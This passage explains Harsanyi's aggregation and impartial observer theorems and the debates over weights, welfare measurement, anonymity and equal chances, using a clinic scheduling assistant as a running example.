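As Pivato puts it, the weights are then unique up to multiplication by a common factor. Weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 20 and 10, but not as weights of 3 and 1.

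Peter Fishburn showed in 1984 that the weights are unique only if this condition holds. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, explain why by applying Harsanyi's theorem to one of the individuals. Suppose the condition fails for Ben, so that he is indifferent whenever everyone else is. The theorem requires the social decision-maker to be indifferent whenever all the individuals are, and Ben meets the same requirement with respect to the others. So his utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. There are then infinitely many ways to take some weight away from Ben and distribute it among the others in those proportions without changing the ranking.

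How often the condition holds depends on what the assistant is deciding. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that it is easy to meet for private goods, if people care only about their own share and can throw some of it away. If everything at stake is shared, such as the temperature of a waiting room, the condition holds only if people's preferences are diverse enough and no two people want exactly the same thing.

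Where it fails, the signs of the weights become unreliable, as they did for Ben and his like-minded wife Carla. This can happen even if no two people want exactly the same thing. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a three-person example, adapted here to the clinic. Dana, a nurse, wants both patients to do well, and her utility is the sum of Ana's and Ben's. An assistant that adds up all three utilities satisfies strong Pareto and in effect maximises twice Ana's utility plus twice Ben's. Weights of 3 for Ana, 3 for Ben and −1 for Dana give the same ranking, and so do weights of −1 for Ana, −1 for Ben and 3 for Dana. Someone shown only the last set would conclude that the assistant was working against both patients.

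Coulhon and Mongin suggest a partial remedy. We can pick a largest possible group of people whose utilities satisfy the condition, and set everyone else's weight to zero. The weights within the group are then unique, but there may be several such groups. With Ben and Carla, for instance, we could keep either one and drop the other. To argue that this choice makes no difference because the two are interchangeable, we need a principle of equal treatment that Harsanyi's theorem does not contain. Coulhon and Mongin therefore call the argument slippery.

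### When preferences change

A profile is a list of preferences or utility functions, one for each individual. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile and a single social ranking, so it does not relate the weights for one profile to those for another.

Suppose that on Tuesday the middling slot suits Ben less well, so his utility for z falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and nothing else changes. On Monday the assistant used an owner weight of 1 and chose z, with a total of 1.3. On Tuesday it might use an owner weight of 3. Then x is worth 3, z is worth 2.3 and y is worth 1, so it books the early slot for Ana. If it had kept the weight at 1, it would have chosen z again, with a total of 1.1. Its ranking on each day satisfies the VNM axioms and strong Pareto, so Harsanyi's theorem does not rule out the switch.

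Sen complained about this in 1986. Mongin quotes him as asking for a derivation of utilitarianism in which the weights all equal 1 and do not depend on the utility functions being added up. If the weights do depend on the utility functions, d'Aspremont and Mongin note, the formula is no longer a utilitarian rule. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that a theory that leaves its user to choose new weights for every profile is incomplete and sometimes gives no guidance at all.

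Harsanyi was unclear about the limits of his result. According to Coulhon and Mongin, he claimed in 1977 that Bentham's rule of maximising the sum of utilities, or rather their average, follows from the theorem. They reply that it cannot, because treating people equally means that swapping Ana's and Ben's utility functions leaves the ranking unchanged, and stating that requirement takes at least two profiles.

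The remedy is to work with many profiles at once. A social welfare functional is a rule that assigns a social ranking to every profile in some range. Coulhon and Mongin were the first to prove a version of Harsanyi's theorem for these functionals, though with an unusually strong condition. Mongin's 1994 version uses the standard framework, in which the profiles contain every possible VNM utility function. He assumes that the social ranking satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference for each profile, and that there are at least three outcomes to draw lotteries from. He also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the social ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities for those two lotteries.

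This last assumption rules out the switch between Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the assistant is indifferent between x and y, which are worth 1 each, and on Tuesday it prefers x by 3 to 1. But Ana's and Ben's utilities for x and y are the same on both days. Only z has changed, and z is irrelevant to the choice between x and y.

Mongin proves that under these assumptions a single set of weights applies to all profiles. Pareto indifference and the independence condition together imply that the ranking of two lotteries depends only on their utility vectors, whichever profile they come from. Since the profiles can contain any numbers, there is one ranking of all possible pairs of utilities for Ana and Ben. That ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, and the mixture argument from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem shows that a weighted sum represents it.

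The weights are also unique up to a common factor, even without Independent Prospects. In a profile where Ben's utility is always 1 minus Ana's, owner weights of 1.01 and a million still give the same ranking. But the rule also covers other profiles, including ones where these weights give different rankings.

Mongin's theorem does not fix the weights. A rule with an owner weight of 3 for every profile satisfies all of his assumptions, as does a rule with an owner weight of 1. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's theorem, add axioms to fix the weights, and arrive at a rule that puts everyone's utility on a 0-to-1 scale.

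### The price of fixed weights

Holding the weights fixed creates a problem, because the profiles in Mongin's theorem are lists of utility functions, not just of preferences. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 gives a new profile, even though his preferences haven't changed. We can no longer offset the multiplication by giving Ben a weight of 0.1, because the weights must be the same for every profile. With equal weights, the assistant has to switch from z to y and treat the larger numbers as information that Ben's gains and losses really are ten times as large.

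D'Aspremont and Mongin isolate this feature by keeping Ana's and Ben's preferences fixed and varying only the scales. Their Theorem 7.1 has four conditions:

- Each person has VNM preferences and is not indifferent between everything, and the rule covers every choice of VNM utilities that represents those preferences.
- The social ranking satisfies continuity and independence for every such choice.
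- If two lotteries have certain utility vectors on one choice of scales, and two lotteries have the same vectors on another choice, the assistant ranks both pairs the same way. This is called Relative Neutrality.
- For any three utility vectors, some choice of scales and some three lotteries produce them. This is called Relative Attainability, and it is weaker than Independent Prospects.

The conclusion is that one set of weights, unique up to a common factor, applies to every choice of scales.

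The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on Relative Neutrality. An assistant might always rank lotteries by the sum of Ana's and Ben's original 0-to-1 utilities, even after those utilities are rescaled. On the original scales, x has the vector (1, 0) and y has the vector (0, 1), and the assistant is indifferent between them. After we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, x still has the vector (1, 0), but now a 10% chance of y, with e otherwise, has the vector (0, 1). The assistant prefers x to that lottery, so it has ranked the same two vectors differently, which violates Relative Neutrality. The theorem therefore excludes this assistant, even though ignoring an arbitrary change of scale seems reasonable.

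Both versions of the theorem imply cardinality and unit comparability, which means that the social ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number and then add a constant to each person's utilities, which may differ from person to person. So the assistant needs a common unit for Ana and Ben but not a common zero. Going from y to z raises Ana's utility by 0.6 and lowers Ben's by 0.3. If we multiply both scales by 50, then add 10 to Ana's and 200 to Ben's, she gains 30 and he loses 15, which is still half as much. If we instead multiply only Ben's scale by 10, he loses 3 while she gains 0.6, so his loss is now larger than her gain.

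Earlier derivations of utilitarianism, such as Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers's in 1977, assumed this property. Mongin shows that once the social ranking depends only on utility vectors, the property is equivalent to the VNM independence axiom. Independence says that mixing two vectors with the same third vector does not change their order. Mixing multiplies both vectors by the same probability and then adds the same amount to Ana's entry in both, and likewise for Ben's, which is a permitted change of unit and zero.

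To do without a common unit, we could require the ranking to stay the same when we rescale each person's utilities separately. Mongin proves that, given strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, only rules under which one person's strict preferences always prevail meet this requirement. For example, an assistant could follow Ana whenever she has a preference and consult Ben only to break ties. It would then accept a near-certain loss for Ben in return for the slightest extra chance of a better slot for Ana, which violates continuity. If the social ranking must also satisfy all the VNM axioms, no rule remains, because any rule would need positive weights for both patients, and multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 can then reverse the assistant's choice between y and z, as we saw.

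D'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge the possible objection that the comparability property is necessary but not sufficient for comparing people's gains and losses. The assistant can use the property to decide which changes of scale to ignore, but not to decide whether to start with 0.7 or 7 as Ben's utility for z. Ben's choices between lotteries are consistent with both numbers.

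## Whether these utilities measure welfare

Ben's preferences don't determine whether his utility for z should be 0.7 or 7, so putting him and Ana on a common scale requires a further judgement. Measuring welfare, or how well off someone is, raises a similar problem even for one person. Ana's utility of 0.6 for z means that she is indifferent between z and a 60% chance of the early slot. It doesn't obviously mean that z would improve her welfare, compared with missing out, by 60% as much as the early slot would.

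Utilitarians add up welfare, as Bentham told his readers to do, but Greaves points out in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2016) that Bentham never argued for adding over other ways of combining people's welfare. Harsanyi's theorem supplies the missing argument only if VNM utilities measure welfare. In exchanges with Harsanyi in the 1970s, Sen disputed that they do, and Weymark formalized the objection in 1991.

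### The objection, premise by premise

The first premise is that we find a person's VNM utilities by offering them lotteries, and use those utilities to predict choices between lotteries. Sen agreed that VNM utilities are important for predicting these choices but saw no obligation to use them whenever we talk about welfare.

The VNM axioms restrict only the order in which a person ranks lotteries, and many sets of numbers give the same order. Squaring Ana's utilities for the outcomes and then averaging gives the wrong ranking, as we saw earlier. But if we average first and then square the result, every pair of lotteries stays in the same order. The coin toss between x and y goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and z from 0.6 to 0.36, so z still ranks higher. Any other increasing transform of the average would also preserve the order.

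Under such a transform, the social ranking no longer follows a plain sum. Let a and b be Ana's and Ben's squared utilities. An assistant that gave their original utilities equal weight now ranks lotteries by √a + √b, although its choices are the same. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, make the same point by cubing the utilities, which turns their weighted sum into a weighted sum of cube roots. Weymark concluded that the linear form has no significance, because it depends on an arbitrary decision to use VNM utilities.

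Finally, a sum of VNM utilities need not be a sum of welfare. Utilitarianism compares one person's gain with another's loss, so it needs numbers whose differences measure differences in welfare. Suppose the squares of the VNM utilities measure welfare. Then z gives Ana 0.36 and Ben 0.49, a total of 0.85, while x and y each give a total of 1. The assistant that adds up VNM utilities still arranges z, but a utilitarian would give the early slot to one of the patients.

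Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish two objections in this argument. Sen objects that the VNM scale may be the wrong scale for welfare, and Weymark objects that the sum is only one way of representing the social ranking. Sen's objection is more serious because it can change which option a utilitarian should choose.

### A cautious person

Suppose that every euro Ana receives, up to €100, adds the same amount to her welfare. But she dislikes risk, and is indifferent between €25 for certain and a coin toss for €100 or nothing. If her VNM utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for €100, it must be 0.5 for €25. Assume that her VNM utility is always the square root of her welfare, with both on 0-to-1 scales, and that the same is true of Ben.

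| Money | Welfare | VNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0 | 0 |
| €25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| €81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| €100 | 1 | 1 |

The first €25 does Ana a third as much good as the next €75. Because she is cautious, someone who saw only her choices might infer that the two amounts do her equal good.

Now suppose the assistant can either give €25 to Ana, who has nothing, or raise Ben's holdings from €25 to €81. Ana would gain 0.5 in VNM utility and Ben 0.4, so an assistant that adds up VNM utilities would help Ana. But Ana would gain 0.25 in welfare and Ben 0.56, so a utilitarian would help Ben.

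Adding VNM utilities here amounts to adding the square roots of people's welfare. Broome's *Modern utilitarianism* gives a similar formula for the priority view, a rival to utilitarianism on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This formula replaces the utilitarian total g1 + g2 + … with f(g1) + f(g2) + …, where g1 is the first person's welfare and f is a curve that flattens as welfare rises. The assistant's formula has the same form, but its curve comes from Ana's and Ben's dislike of risk, not from a moral view about the worse off.

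### Harsanyi's reply, and Broome's

Harsanyi replied in 1977 that Sen's objection was only about terminology. If individuals and policymakers all satisfy the axioms, he argued, policymakers should maximise a weighted sum of VNM utilities, and refusing to call these utilities welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who quotes the exchange, thinks Harsanyi failed to grasp Sen's concern. Harsanyi was right that relabelling Ana's utilities would not change any decision. But if there are independent facts about her welfare, as in the money example, they can support a different decision, and Harsanyi gave no reason to think that there are no such facts.

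Broome proposes taking preferences out of the theorem. In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008), he remarks that it was natural for Harsanyi, as an economist, to present his arguments in terms of preferences. On Broome's reading, each person's ranking orders lotteries by how good they are for that person, and the social ranking orders them by how good they are overall. The proof stays the same, but the Pareto condition becomes the claim that if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

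Building the VNM scale from what is better for Ana, rather than from what she prefers, helps if her caution is just nerves. The coin toss for €100 may be better for her than €25, even though she is indifferent between them. If its goodness for her is its expected welfare, the new scale will match her welfare exactly. But someone could argue that caution is a reasonable attitude to her own good, so the toss is no better for her than €25. In that case, the new scale would also fail to match her welfare.

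Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive notion of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If he is right, there is no prior scale of goodness that the VNM scale could conflict with. His reply depends on this claim more than on replacing preferences with betterness, since that doesn't fix a scale by itself.

Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse also argued that expected utility theory contains more than a ranking, because it includes the operation of mixing lotteries. This operation plays a role like laying rods end to end when we measure length. Squared lengths would also put rods in the right order, but the squared length of two joined rods isn't the sum of their separate squared lengths. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that he and Sen had ignored a real feature of the theory, but he still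 rejected the proposal as a defence of Harsanyi. Weymark also argued that another of Broome's proposals relies on comparisons of how strong people's preferences are, which the VNM axioms do not supply.

### Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem

Sen objected that Harsanyi had no independent concept of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin respond by imagining a classical utilitarian who has already assigned welfare levels g1 to Ana and g2 to Ben, on a common scale, and who ranks sure outcomes by g1 + g2. They assume that each person's welfare ranks sure outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences, but not that either welfare scale is a VNM utility.

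Welfare must also vary continuously, and it must be possible to change one person's welfare without changing the other's. Both of these technical conditions hold for money that people can throw away.

The crucial assumption, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call Assumption H, is that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi imposed these conditions on every social decision-maker, so he had to impose them on a utilitarian too, and Sen doesn't question them in his objection.

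The proof starts by applying Harsanyi's theorem to the utilitarian. The utilitarian's VNM utility W must be b1·u1 + b2·u2, where u1 and u2 are Ana's and Ben's VNM utilities and b1 and b2 are weights. (We can set the constant to zero.) On sure outcomes, W also has to agree with the ranking by total welfare, so W is some increasing function f of g1 + g2. Since u1 orders sure outcomes as g1 does, it is an increasing function f1 of g1, and u2 is an increasing function f2 of g2. Putting these together gives

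f(g1 + g2) = b1·f1(g1) + b2·f2(g2).

Now transfer a little welfare from Ben to Ana. The total stays the same, so the left side does too, and Ana's term on the right must rise by exactly as much as Ben's falls. If we repeat the transfer with Ben at the same starting level but Ana at a different one, Ben's term falls by the same amount as before, so Ana's must rise by the same amount as before. Equal steps in her welfare are therefore equal steps in her VNM utility, wherever she starts. This makes f1 a straight line, and f2 is a straight line for the same reason. Each person's welfare is thus a VNM utility after all. (A theorem about equations of this form, which Fleurbaey and Mongin take from Rado and Baker, covers cases where only some combinations of welfare levels are possible.)

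The last step applies Harsanyi's theorem again, this time to any social decision-maker who satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. Such a decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of VNM utilities. We now know that g1 and g2 are VNM utilities, so the decision-maker maximises a weighted sum of welfare. Under strong Pareto, the weights are positive.

In the money example, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ana or Ben gets €100, and the other gets nothing. Each is indifferent between this toss and getting €25 each for certain, so Pareto indifference requires the utilitarian to be indifferent too. But total welfare is 1 however the coin lands and only 0.5 under the certain arrangement, so by independence the utilitarian must prefer the toss. Assumption H therefore fails in this example, and a utilitarian who accepts the example has to give up either the VNM axioms or the Pareto condition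 for lotteries.

Fleurbaey and Mongin regard that as the only serious way out. They note that it means attacking Harsanyi's premises, not accepting them and denying that his conclusion concerns utilitarianism. An earlier strategy of Mongin's assumed directly that a person prefers one coin toss to another when the welfare gain on heads exceeds the loss on tails, which they concede begged the question. Assumption H is less direct, but it still excludes Ana's combination of caution and linear welfare, so a critic who finds that combination plausible has a reason to reject the assumption.

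Their theorem still allows unequal weights, which they concede is a weakness, but they consider the measurement of welfare the decisive step towards utilitarianism.

### Was there anything to disagree about?

Greaves thinks Fleurbaey and Mongin concede too much to Sen, because introducing g1 and g2 as separate quantities presupposes that "welfare" already referred to something definite, independently of choices between lotteries. Sen did hold this view, and he wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a character resembling Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers stand for if they aren't VNM utilities, and the other character answers that they come from introspection.

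Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup" and compares it to asking whether a cubic parcel that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer is yes if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but no if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which it means. Similarly, people before the 1940s could say which of two lives was better for someone, but what they said about how much better it was may not have referred to any one scale. If so, Harsanyi only chose a precise meaning for a vague word.

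Whether these utilities measure welfare depends on how good the rival scales are. One rival counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and another uses whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to underlie happiness. Greaves objects that neither has to match how much a change matters to the person, whereas the VNM scale comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either always meant something on the VNM scale or was indeterminate between that scale and others.

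If the scale of welfare was indeterminate, Harsanyi proved less than he thought. The claim that overall good is a sum of welfare was neither true nor false until someone fixed the scale, so he cannot have proved what Bentham believed. With another scale, the same theorem would support something like the priority view. The money example also becomes harder to state, because we would have to explain what makes each euro worth the same to Ana.

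*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) addresses the complaint that utilitarians must assume welfare to be precisely measurable. Its version of Harsanyi's approach does not rely on a VNM scale, because it does not require individuals or the social ranking to satisfy the VNM axioms.

### What a weight means on each reading

If Sen and Weymark are right, a weight determines how much one person's strength of preference, as shown by the risks they take, counts relative to another's. It need not correspond to any fixed degree of moral concern. Suppose Ana's welfare is the square of her VNM utility, Ben's welfare equals his, and the assistant gives their utilities equal weight. Moving Ana from missing out to z raises her utility by 0.6 and her welfare by 0.36, so each unit of her welfare counts about 1.67 times as much as a unit of Ben's. Moving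 her from z to the early slot raises her utility by 0.4 and her welfare by 0.64, so each unit counts only 0.625 times as much. An owner weight of 1 on utility therefore favours Ana's welfare over the first step and Ben's over the second.

This cannot happen on Fleurbaey and Mongin's account, because they take each person's welfare to be a VNM utility. Once welfare is on a common scale, an owner weight of 3 means any gain for Ana counts three times as much as an equal gain for Ben. Greaves's account allows the same interpretation if we also have a standard for comparing people. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

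Broome's view rules out such a weight. As the philosopher Jake Nebel explains it, judging whether one person's benefit counts for more than another's also determines which benefit is larger. Ana's gain therefore cannot be equal to Ben's and still count three times as much towards overall good. An assistant that favours its owner would have to rank options by something other than how good they are overall.

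## Arguments for equal weights

Harsanyi's theorem permits any positive weights, so equal weights require another premise. One candidate is anonymity, the requirement that the social ranking not depend on which person has which utility. Another, from Harsanyi's first paper on ethics, is that we should rank societies as an observer would if she had an equal chance of being any of their members.

### Anonymity

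Anonymity requires the assistant to be indifferent between any utility vector and any reordering of it, so (0.6, 0.7) is as good as (0.7, 0.6). D'Aspremont and Mongin can state this condition, which Harsanyi's single profile does not allow, because their rule covers every choice of VNM utilities that represents people's preferences and so ranks all possible vectors.

Their Theorem 7.2 places three conditions on the ranking of vectors:

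- Raising one person's utility without lowering anyone else's makes a vector better.
- Anonymity holds.
- The ranking satisfies VNM independence.

The assistant therefore ranks vectors by the unweighted sum of their entries. In Theorem 7.3, d'Aspremont and Mongin replace anonymity with continuity, and the weights can then be any positive numbers.

If the assistant scores each vector (a, b) at w1·a + w2·b, it scores (1, 0) at w1 and (0, 1) at w2. These vectors contain the same numbers in a different order, so anonymity requires them to have the same score, which means w1 = w2. With more people, the same argument works for any two of them.

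Theorem 7.2 does not need continuity, because its other conditions already rank every vector. Since (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6) are equally good, independence implies that a 50–50 mixture of them, (0.65, 0.65), is as good as either. In the same way, every vector is as good as the one that gives both patients the average of its two entries, and the first condition ranks these equal-entry vectors by size. The early slot for Ana is therefore as good as (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than two middling slots.

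### What anonymity takes for granted

Anonymity excludes no assistant with positive weights until we decide which scales to apply it to, because we can make any positive weights equal by rescaling. For example, an assistant with an owner weight of 3 fails anonymity on the original 0-to-1 scales, where it scores (1, 0) at 3 and (0, 1) at 1. It passes if we put the owner's utility on a 0-to-3 scale, which makes both weights 1.

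Theorem 7.2 leaves that decision open. On the original scales, equal weights make giving Ana the early slot as good as giving it to Ben. If we first multiply Ben's utilities by 10, equal weights make giving Ana the slot only as good as a 10% chance of giving it to Ben, with nothing for either patient otherwise. We need to know how Ana's gain compares with Ben's before we can choose between these rankings.

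Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing levels (whether Ana is worse off than Ben) from comparing differences (whether she would gain more than he would). Adding up utilities requires comparing differences, but Harsanyi points out that with a scale like the VNM scale, comparable levels are enough. If missing out would leave Ana and Ben equally badly off, and the early slot would leave them equally well off, then they gain the same amount from the slot, which gives their scales a common unit.

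Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use levels to state a version of anonymity that does not depend on the choice of scales. Under their Principle of Impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. If the levels match as just described, x and y differ only in this way, so they are equally good. Ana's and Ben's weights on the original scales must then be equal, and the argument does not require us to say how large the gain was.

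The principle is demanding because it applies to every pair of levels. Suppose that a middling slot would also leave Ana and Ben equally well off. Getting one instead of missing out would then have to add the same amount to overall good for Ana as for Ben. With equal weights, it adds 0.6 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. So either the middling slot leaves Ben better off than Ana, or one of the premises is false. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude more generally that everyone must have the same attitude to risks to their well-being, which they find incredible.

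### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953) took a different approach in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, imagining an observer who doesn't know her own income or anything else about herself that might sway her. Mongin and Pivato introduce the idea with a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. We can't tell whether he is judging fairly or looking after himself. If he knew as little about himself as the observer does, we would have no reason to suspect bias. By 1977 Harsanyi was explicit that the observer must not know her own tastes either.

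The observer compares positions, such as being Ana when Ben gets the early slot. Each position includes the person's tastes as well as their circumstances. The theorem has three premises:

- The observer's preferences over lotteries on these positions satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The social ranking of lotteries is the observer's ranking when she has an equal chance of being each person.
- If the observer is certain to be a particular person, she ranks lotteries as that person does. This is the principle of acceptance.

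By the first premise, the observer has a VNM utility V. By the second, the social value of a lottery L is the value of L to an observer with a 50% chance of being Ana and a 50% chance of being Ben. Since V averages over chances,

W(L) = ½·V(L, as Ana) + ½·V(L, as Ben).

So far, nothing connects V(L, as Ana) with what Ana wants. An observer who hated early mornings could imagine herself in Ana's place and still rank the early slot last. Acceptance excludes this. It makes V(L, as Ana) a VNM utility for Ana, which we can call U1, and V(L, as Ben) a VNM utility for Ben. With n people, the result is

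W(L) = (1/n)·(U1(L) + U2(L) + … + Un(L)).

The economist William Vickrey published a similar argument in 1945. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report Mongin's view that Vickrey's argument has no ethical significance because it contains nothing like acceptance.

U1 must be a rescaling of Ana's original utility. The observer chooses the rescaling by placing "missing out as Ana" and "the early slot as Ana" on her own scale, and Ana's preferences determine the values of the outcomes in between. Suppose the observer thinks Ana is in more pain than Ben, and assigns 0 to missing out as Ana, 0.9 to the early slot as Ana, 0.4 to missing out as Ben, and 1 to the early slot as Ben.

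| Outcome | Value as Ana | Value as Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: Ana gets the early slot | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y: Ben gets the early slot | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z: each gets a middling slot | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Acceptance requires the value of z as Ana to be six-tenths of the way from 0 to 0.9, and its value as Ben to be seven-tenths of the way from 0.4 to 1. The observer chooses z.

On the original 0-to-1 scales, this observer gives Ana a weight of 0.45 (half of 0.9) and Ben a weight of 0.3 (half of the distance from 0.4 to 1). The owner weight is 1.5, even though the observer had an equal chance of being either patient. An observer who thought the early slot was an equal gain for both patients, but had a 60% chance of being Ana, would rank all lotteries exactly as this observer does. More generally, Mongin and Pivato point out that the 1/n in the formula has no meaning until the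 utilities it multiplies are fixed.

### Why the chances should be equal

According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi's case for equal probability rests on Laplace's Principle of Insufficient Reason, which tells us to give possibilities the same probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle contains no claim that people deserve equal treatment.

A familiar objection to the principle is that its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we include Ben's wife Carla and count people, the observer has a one-third chance of being each of the three. If we count households, she has a one-half chance of being Ana and a one-quarter chance of being each of the others. Harsanyi's argument requires us to count people, but ignorance alone gives us no reason to choose people over households.

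One response is to keep the equal chances for a moral reason. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, for example, find the observer's equal chance plausible as an expression of ethical impartiality. Mongin and Pivato object that this defeats the purpose of the argument, which was to derive as much as possible from ignorance and as little as possible from moral premises. They are right that it makes the argument less ambitious, because equal treatment is then a premise, much as it is with anonymity.

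Another response is to let the observer form her own probabilities. Edi Karni and Mongin independently developed versions of the theorem that do this. The probabilities are then generally unequal, and each set of beliefs an observer might hold gives a different social ranking. An observer who was 75% confident of being Ana would count Ana's gains three times as much as equal gains for Ben.

### Observers who disagree

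Even with equal chances, a second observer might compare the two lives differently. Suppose she assigns 0 to missing out as Ana and 1 to the early slot as Ana, but 0.4 and 0.9 to the same positions as Ben. Her averages are 0.7 for x, 0.45 for y and 0.675 for z, so she chooses x, the early slot for Ana. The first observer chose z, yet both observers satisfy all three premises.

Harsanyi conceded in 1977 that his axioms do not force all observers to agree, but he thought they would agree if they knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture. His 2008 article explains why. It describes an "extended utility function" whose inputs are the resources available to a person and a list of the personal characteristics that account for differences in taste. Since the list covers every relevant difference between people, the function is the same for everyone. If two observers disagree about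 Ana and Ben, they are estimating this function differently, and at least one of them is mistaken.

Harsanyi admitted that we know little about the function and should expect errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He also thought that economists and philosophers had exaggerated the difficulty of judging ordinary pleasures and calamities. He was less confident about a group who claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric form of abstract art, since an outsider may be unable to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

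This reply works if the function measures something psychologists could in principle discover, such as satisfaction. But the observer's ranking is a preference between lives. Two observers could agree on every fact about Ana's pain and Ben's anxiety and still differ over which life they would rather have. To rule this out, Harsanyi needs the observer to care only about the quantity the function measures, and none of the three premises requires that.

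It is also unclear how much of another person's life an observer can imagine living. Mongin and Pivato remark that someone might imagine some features of being Cleopatra or Shakespeare, but presumably not all. And if the observer sets aside all her own preferences, she may no longer be anyone in particular, so it is hard to say whose judgement we are consulting. Later proofs of the theorem by Karni and Weymark in 1998, and by Zvi Safra and Einat Weissengrin in 2003, require less imagination, because the observer needs preferences over only some of the possible lotteries on positions.

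### A more cautious observer

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. He argued that they would follow the maximin rule, which favours the arrangement whose worst-off members do best, instead of maximising average utility. He also argued that they should not use probabilities at all.

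In the first observer's table, the worst position is worth 0.4 under x, 0 under y and 0.54 under z, so maximin also selects z. But if the clinic had to choose between x and an arrangement worth 0.41 to each patient, maximin would select the second, even though it gives Ana 0.49 less than x and Ben only 0.01 more.

An observer who dreads ending up as Ana without a slot doesn't have to go this far. She can give that position a very low value and still take averages. Suppose the first observer lowers it from 0 to −1. Her averages become 0.65 for x, 0 for y and 0.48 for z, so she now gives the early slot to Ana. The result therefore depends on the observer's own attitude to risk, which is subjective, as the economist Prasanta Pattanaik noticed in 1968. Observers may thus disagree because some are more cautious than others, but caution alone is not a reason to abandon averages. An observer who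 abandons them, as Rawls did, must reject one of the other premises.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Rawls had no good reason to forbid probabilities. On their reading, he assumed that using probabilities requires Laplace's principle, and they deny that it does. They find Harsanyi's 1975 reply to Rawls persuasive. Thibault Gajdos and Feriel Kandil take an intermediate position, letting the observer consider a whole set of probabilities for who she might be. One of their rules combines the sum of people's utilities with the lowest individual utility.

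### Two kinds of lottery

The observer faces an identity lottery, which determines who she will be, and an outcome lottery, which determines what happens to that person. In *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) question whether she should treat the two lotteries alike.

Suppose the observer assigns 1 to getting the early slot and 0 to missing out, whichever patient she is. If the clinic gives the slot to Ana, the observer has a 50% chance of getting it, because she has a 50% chance of being Ana. If the clinic tosses a coin, her chance is also 50%, so Harsanyi's observer has to be indifferent between the two. A fair-minded person might prefer the coin toss because it gives both patients a real chance, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 against the aggregation theorem. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that "the great lottery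 of (pre-)life" had already given everyone an equal chance of being Ana, so another lottery would be superfluous.

Differences in people's attitudes to risk raise a further problem. Suppose the clinic will toss a coin and Ana is more comfortable with such gambles than Ben. An observer might then prefer to face the coin toss as Ana. Harsanyi's observer can't, because she values the toss at 0.5 in either role. Grant and colleagues point out that this fits poorly with Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which requires her to adopt Ana's preferences about the risks Ana faces.

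Their alternative keeps acceptance but restricts independence. Ana and Ben satisfy independence for outcome lotteries, and the observer satisfies it for identity lotteries. With some technical conditions, they derive

W(L) = ½·f1(U1(L)) + ½·f2(U2(L)),

where f1 and f2 are increasing functions that may be curved. If both are square roots, giving Ana the slot scores 0.5 and tossing a coin for it scores about 0.71, so the observer prefers the toss. The functions flatten out in this way if and only if she prefers real chances to accidents of birth. They are the same for everyone if and only if she doesn't mind which person she is when facing similar risks. They are straight lines, which gives Harsanyi's sum, if and only if she treats the two kinds of lottery as equivalent. Grant and colleagues published the final version of this result in *Econometrica* in 2010.

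The new formula keeps the equal chances, so this objection applies to the addition of utilities, not to equal treatment. An observer who prefers the coin toss also violates independence, one of the premises of the aggregation theorem, because her social ranking puts the toss above both of its possible results.

### Whether the observer is a utilitarian

The economist John Roemer rejected Harsanyi's interpretation in the title of a 2008 essay, *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite it alongside Sen's objection that VNM utilities need not measure welfare, and that objection applies here. Under Acceptance, the observer adopts people's caution along with their tastes. If Ana's and Ben's VNM utilities are the square roots of their welfare, as in the earlier money example, the observer averages those square roots and so helps Ana where a utilitarian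 would help Ben.

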